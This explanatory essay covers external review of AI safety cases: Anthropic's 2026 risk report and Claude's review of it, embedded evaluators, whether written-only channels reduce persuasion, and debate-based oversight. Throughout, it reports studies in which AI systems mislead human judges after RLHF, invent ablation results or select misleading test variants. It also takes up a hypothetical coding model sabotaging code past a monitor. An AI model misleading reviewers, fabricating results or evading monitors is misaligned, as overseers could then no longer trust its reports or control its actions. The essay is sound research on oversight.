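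Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covered, reviewed one section, and the report included that review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave the model access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew, and the model took 24 minutes to complete the review.

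Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section candid and mostly faithful to the internal record, and made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly.
- Some of the evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without behaving as well elsewhere.
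- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. Claude argued that the company could have published a less detailed account.

The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the stated risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway, with the criticisms attached.

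Criticisms that stay in print can be more informative to readers than issues that disappear during private revision. Claude could also search internal messages that METR would have had to ask about. But Anthropic trained and instructed Claude, and controlled the publication of its answer. Criticism of the developer is some evidence that the model was not merely defending the company, but not evidence that it found the worst problems. A model that shared a fault with the models under review might not recognise it.

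In the long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, shares Claude's concern about the leaked tests and finds several of the safety arguments in Anthropic's report weaker than expected. Mowshowitz still welcomes Anthropic's report because it disclosed embarrassing failures that the company could have kept quiet, but warns that this judgment would change if the company had held back worse ones.

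Two of those failures show that asking a company questions can miss problems its staff don't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. METR's review of that report did not cover the sections on biological and chemical weapons. If METR had sent a checklist on the subject, the staff who answered it could honestly have said they knew of no gap.

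The other failure again involved the chain of thought. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic found that its training process had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several models to grading. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. METR had uncovered a problem of this kind by asking a follow-up question in 2025, but that exchange could not ensure that later models would be free of it.

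No outside organisation had reviewed the August report at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had given the Trust the power to request such reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that required outside review only when a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic's own judgment about its redactions therefore helped determine whether an outsider would see them.

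### Assessors inside the company

Some evaluators want to see more than a company tells them in its answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees. Until recently, these testers often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, so they missed any problems that arose during training or while the company used the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

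A limited exercise at Anthropic gives some support to this view. A member of METR's staff attacked the company's internal monitoring system and, according to Mowshowitz, found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. An outsider who only read a description of the system would have been less likely to find them.

Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, whose staff would become "embedded assessors".

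Outside reviewers who work inside an AI developer have narrower access than its employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment, or the controls on them, during training, evaluation and internal use. It will also study whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

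AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One complaint is that limits on talking to staff hide information. In the 2025 review of Anthropic, METR wanted to compare the company's official answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen those answers. Assessors who can speak only to people the company selects can't make that comparison as reliably.

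Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI says the programme fulfils commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger September pledge. On the day of the announcement, Altman told a conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Neither OpenAI nor Altman explained in these statements why the assessors should have less access than employees.

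OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses a request for documents or interviews, Apollo should at least be able to tell readers about the refusal. Such disclosures, like METR's about silent exits and redactions, let readers discount a favourable finding, though not by an exact amount, because outsiders don't know what the missing information would have shown.

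In December 2026, six companies pledged to hire auditors. If a company can replace its auditors after a critical report, they could develop the same habits of tact that METR described. They will also spend more time with the company's staff than someone who reads a document, so they will have more chances to catch false claims and to come to like the people making them.

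## Would a restricted channel blunt persuasion in safety case review?

Assessors who work beside an AI developer's staff may come to like them. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the two groups apart and letting reviewers see only written submissions. For that rule to make reviewers more accurate, five things have to be true:

1. Cues, such as charm or a confident tone, cause much of the influence that misleads reviewers.
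2. The restriction removes those cues.
3. Enough information survives for the reviewer to judge the case.
4. The reviewer can check that information.
5. The advocate cannot adapt to the new format or go around it.

The answer depends on whether the advocate is the developer's staff or an AI system that drafts the safety case and answers questions about it.

### How much of the influence comes from cues

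Staff who spend weeks on calls with a reviewer can benefit from being likeable and well known. Likeable people are more persuasive on video than in writing, and reviewers judged a paper's data more favorably when a Nobel laureate's name was on the paper.

Much of what staff tell reviewers is content that they could also put in writing. METR withdrew one objection because Anthropic privately explained why a model refused fewer requests. If that explanation was wrong, it could have misled METR just as well in a letter. One argument for the restriction is that contact also creates goodwill, which made METR more careful about what it criticised. Letters would probably create less goodwill, although a company that controls access to its models would still have some influence over the reviewer.

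Cues seem to matter less when the advocate is an AI system. In the experiments on political persuasion, AI's lead over people depended heavily on making many factual claims, which are content even when they are false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar problem on tasks with right answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. On a question-answering task, people judging a model's answers made errors 42.9% of the time before this training and 58.5% after it. They also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less, so the problem came partly from what the training rewarded.

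Limits on length and speed can still weaken an AI advocate, but they seem to work mainly by reducing the number of claims it makes. The regulator would therefore be restricting content as well as persuasive cues.

### What a written rule takes away

For human advocates, allowing only written submissions would remove many of the cues that matter for persuasion. Staff could still play down a bad result through layout, as on the Columbia slide, but a template or a careful reader can correct for that.

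Requiring written submissions would barely restrict an AI system that already argues in text. The regulator would have to limit how much is submitted instead, for instance by allowing only twenty claims, each with a reference to its evidence. A developer short of space would be tempted to cut the caveats first. The regulator could exempt test records from the limit, but the developer might then move its arguments into an appendix of those records. The exemption would therefore have to cover only unedited material, such as the logs that test software produces.

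### What reviewers can learn from a document

The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had very little contact with the company and still found serious faults. But according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also didn't know whether the "AI model" included long-term memory and tool access. They spent time reconstructing details that DeepMind could have supplied in a few written sentences.

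Some information is harder to put in a document. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. A reviewer who receives only an argument for releasing a finished model will see few of those decisions. Calls with staff might reveal some of them, but design records and minutes would too.

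Records also help reviewers find results that the advocate left out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. In one experiment, the researchers offered a system five versions of a project and changed the test scores so that the version with the worst training results scored best. The system chose that version 49% of the time, but never chose it with the original scores. A reader of the final paper would see one good result and not the four alternatives.

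The researchers then asked a separate AI model to audit projects for four kinds of fault, including this kind of selection. Half the projects had the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the AI auditor received | Accuracy across the four faults | Share of selection cases caught | False alarms about selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 67% | 27% |

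The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, and a real developer might hide faults better. Still, the auditor did little better than chance when given only the paper, and improved greatly without talking to anyone. A regulator could therefore restrict the developer's arguments while requiring it to hand over more of its records.

When the advocate is an AI, losing live contact matters less in one way, because a chatbot's pauses and awkward phrases reveal little. But a ban on all contact would prevent reviewers from putting the same question to several fresh copies of the AI system and comparing the answers, a check that isn't possible with human staff. A contradiction would be worth investigating, though agreement would prove little because the copies may share an error.

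### Whether the reviewer can check the submission

Reviewers of a safety case written by people often have similar training to its authors, but experts can still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If three reviewers each caught 44% independently, together they would catch about 82% (1 − 0.56³). Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the true figure would be lower.

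Checking an AI's claims can increase misplaced trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from an older model, GPT-4, and let them research the answers online. The participants knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. After their research they had more confidence in its answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who looks up the claims in a safety case may likewise find that most are true and trust the rest too readily.

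These participants lacked expert knowledge, and a safety reviewer could use AI to help with checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers, including copies with no planted errors. On those copies, an expert panel judged fewer than 10% of most systems' objections to be clearly false. This suggests AI checkers won't necessarily overwhelm a reviewer with bad objections. The result doesn't show how many real faults they would miss, which matters more for safety.

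### How advocates adapt

Companies adjust their language when they learn how readers assess it. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied the reports that American public companies file with their regulator. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and investors' software began using it to score companies' tone. Companies that expected many machine readers then started avoiding the listed words, but did not similarly avoid words from an older general dictionary. Managers at these companies also spoke in more positive and excited voices on investor calls, which software can analyse too.

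This evidence is observational, but the timing makes it fairly convincing. Staff at AI developers would have the same incentive to learn which phrases satisfy a safety reviewer. They could also get around a written rule by speaking to the reviewer's superiors, briefing journalists or hiring a former reviewer to write the submission. A regulator can forbid private contact and publish every exchange, but it can't stop a company from making its case in public.

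An AI system can adapt within a single review. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, which test a system with one part removed, the AI author often invented some, and the paper's score went up. The researchers tried telling the AI author not to invent results and also giving it the real experimental results, a step they found particularly important. A regulator that accepts written answers from an AI should therefore check each reported test against a record that the AI could not edit.

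An advocate can also influence the AI tools that reviewers use. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only a paper's presentation raised its scores from AI reviewers, though the gains levelled off when the evidence had real gaps. Even if requiring written submissions works well with human readers, it could fail if reviewers rely on an AI summary.

Reviewers adapt too, particularly when they are overworked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, built a mathematical model in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by surface signs. If most reviewers check carefully, exploratory work is rewarded. If many low-effort papers arrive, reviewers save time by relying on surface signs, which rewards low-effort papers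 even more. A community can settle into either pattern under the same rules, and a small reform may not be enough to shift it from surface judgments to careful checking. The model illustrates a risk from incentives and does not forecast what will happen at any journal or regulator. But it suggests that a format which makes submissions easy to produce needs a matching increase in money and time for checking them.

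### A numerical illustration

A simple model with invented numbers can compare what a restriction removes with what it costs. Suppose that a reviewer gives each safety case a score:

score = true quality + persuasion + noise.

Persuasion here means any influence unrelated to quality, and noise covers the reviewer's random mistakes and missing information. If the three vary independently, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality measures how accurate the reviewer is:

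accuracy = V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(persuasion) + V(noise)],

where V means variance, a measure of how much something differs from one case to another.

Suppose that with free contact, the variance is 1 from the signal, 1 from persuasion and 0.5 from noise. Accuracy is then 1 / 2.5 = 0.40. If a rule requiring written submissions halves the persuasion variance to 0.5 but raises noise to 0.75 because reviewers lose some information, accuracy rises to 1 / 2.25 = 0.44. If most of the persuasion is in the content, the same rule might reduce the persuasion variance only to 0.9, and accuracy would fall to 1 / 2.65 = 0.38.

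The rule helps only if it reduces the variance due to persuasion by more than the variance it adds as noise. In this example it adds 0.25, so the variance due to persuasion has to fall from 1 to below 0.75. If the rule initially halves that variance but the advocate then regains more than half of the loss, the rule becomes harmful.

Changing the assumptions can make the restriction look better:

| Assumption | Free contact | Rule cuts persuasion to 0.5 | Rule cuts persuasion to 0.9 |
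|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Average score of four reviewers | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| One reviewer, with weak cases argued harder | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the noise to a quarter if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't reduce persuasion that sways them all equally. This is why even the less effective rule helps slightly in the second row. But if the submission leaves out a fact, all four reviewers lack it, so averaging would remove less noise than the table assumes.

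In the last row, developers with weaker cases put more effort into persuasion, represented by a correlation of −0.5 between quality and persuasion. Accuracy is the squared correlation between scores and quality. Reviewers are much less accurate under this assumption, and a rule that halves persuasion helps them more. An honest developer with a sound case may not bother to polish its presentation, so this row is perhaps more realistic than the first.

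The model omits two of the most serious problems. It treats persuasion as a fixed quantity, but a real advocate would study the rule and work around it. It also assumes that true quality reaches the reviewer undistorted, but the advocate selects the evidence. A developer that runs a noisy test ten times and reports only the best result gains, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations of the test's random error, whether it reports that result on a call or in a letter.

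Variance also does not measure persuasion that raises every score equally. Such persuasion would not change which cases rank highest, but a safety reviewer compares each case with a required standard, so some unsafe systems would pass.

### One safety case under four procedures

Imagine that a developer wants to use a coding model, K, throughout its own systems. Its safety case argues that an automated monitor would catch K if it tried to sabotage the company's code, and reports that the monitor caught 95% of attacks in testing. A regulator could review this case in four ways:

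- **Free contact:** reviewers read the case, request records, and call or message staff whenever they like.
- **One submission:** reviewers read the case and decide, with no questions.
- **Written questions:** reviewers also send questions and requests for records, and the developer replies in writing.
- **Judgment first:** each reviewer starts with a plain description of K and the test results, without the developer's argument. The reviewer records how K could cause harm, what evidence would be convincing and a provisional verdict. The review then continues with the full case and written questions.

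The table gives a rough judgment of how each procedure would deal with six faults in the case. No experiment has compared all four.

| Fault in the safety case | Free contact | One submission | Written questions | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote the test attacks, and K might write subtler ones | Likely caught, but staff may talk reviewers out of it | Likely caught | Likely caught | Likely caught |
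| The report leaves out four of twelve rounds of testing | Caught if someone asks | Missed | Caught if someone asks | Caught if someone asks |
| The monitor does not cover jobs that run overnight | Likely caught | Suspected at most | Likely caught | Likely caught |
| Staff often ignore the monitor's alerts | May come out in conversation | Missed | Caught only from alert records | Caught only from alert records |
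| A software bug counts crashed tests as caught attacks | Caught only from logs | Missed | Caught only from logs | Caught only from logs |
| K could mislead the people who approve its code | Easily missed | Easily missed | Easily missed | More likely caught |

A single submission is the worst option because, although it protects reviewers from charm, it also prevents them from finding out anything the developer omitted. Free contact has an advantage over written questions when staff know something awkward that no reviewer thinks to ask about. An engineer might mention on a call that the alerts are a nuisance, but would probably not write it in an official reply. Live questions are also faster, but written replies leave a record.

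Written questions work only if the reviewer knows what to ask. In consultancy, an arrangement used in AI oversight research, one advocate argues for an answer that may be wrong while a judge asks questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by far the most common cause of error in consultancy was the judge's failure to draw out the key evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), consultancy did not help people judge unfamiliar scientific topics. Their accuracy was 51.3% before the session and 48.8% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. These judges were not experts and could not demand test logs, so safety reviewers should do better. But the result suggests that a long exchange of questions is not proof of a good review.

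The main benefit of judging first is that the developer's headings don't limit the reviewer's list of hazards. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and how serious that harm would be, then compare their conclusions with the developer's. It also recommends that they do this individually before discussing it as a group. *Biased and Biasing* describes a similar procedure in forensic science called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the evidence from a crime before seeing the suspect's, so that knowledge of the suspect doesn't influence the findings. The FBI emphasized this order more after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, an error that investigators attributed partly to circular reasoning.

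People can still be persuaded after they record a judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's recommendation. In their final estimates, their first judgment had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's recommendation had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved toward the AI's recommendation whether or not it was better than their first estimate.

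Non-experts can also abandon correct judgments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 before and after an AI argued for one side. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Recording their first judgments did not prevent the drop, but it let the researchers measure it. In a safety review, recording a reviewer's first judgment would similarly show which objections the reviewer dropped after the developer replied, and the regulator could require a reason for each. Those reasons would help explain why the number of issues fell, which a published total cannot do.

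If K answered the reviewers' questions itself, each written exchange would take seconds, and they could ask hundreds of questions. An AI with access to internal messages might even report that staff ignore the alerts, as Claude reported problems that Anthropic had played down in its draft. But K would also be arguing for its own release. In DeepMind's tests, current models could sway people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected, according to the outside review of the company's safety case. Reviewers would need to get the logs directly from the testing software, and they would still need time to read K's answers.

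### When the reviewer cannot check the reasoning

Suppose K's successor writes a 300-page argument for its own safety, using mathematics that none of the reviewers can follow. Even if they receive it in a template, without the company's name and with written answers to every question, they might still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

In the numerical model, true quality would then have little effect on the score. If reviewers pick up only a fifth of any difference in quality, the variance from quality falls from 1 to 0.04. Accuracy is then about 0.03 both with free contact and under the rule that halves persuasion. The restriction would make reviewers harder to sway but wouldn't give them a better basis for deciding.

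Reviewers who cannot check an AI's argument could reject the safety case, since a safety review starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A restricted channel might make this easier, because reviewers would not have to disappoint people they had come to like. But they would reject sound arguments as well as false ones, and developers would press them to accept the AI's reasoning on trust. Formal proofs would partly solve this problem, because a computer can check each step, but someone would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe the real model.

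Reviewers might do better with a second advocate who argues the other side. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate between two AI advocates improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while people who dealt with one advocate did not improve. Debate also raised accuracy among people with mainstream views about Covid-19, from 64.2% to 71.1%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with human advocates, found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with one advocate. It found no significant difference between the two formats when the advocates were AIs.

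Much of the benefit of debate may come from seeing both cases rather than from the advocates' replies to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was right 68% of the time with one advocate, 75% after reading separate arguments for both sides, and 77% after a debate. A regulator could therefore commission a written case against release without arranging a hearing. The DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases were a step in this direction.

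A weaker AI judge might not be able to replace the reviewer. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not help most of the AI judges they tested, and made some less accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advocates settle their disagreements one step at a time instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3% but made the stronger judges slightly less accurate. The best format may depend on what the reviewer can follow. Agreement between two AI advocates is also less reassuring if both are mistaken or if they cooperate to deceive the judge.

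All of these methods are still limited by the reviewer's ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied contests between an AI system and a weaker overseer in four games, including debate and a search for sabotage hidden in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the other system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people successfully worked with an AI on difficult questions, and concluded that the people probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.
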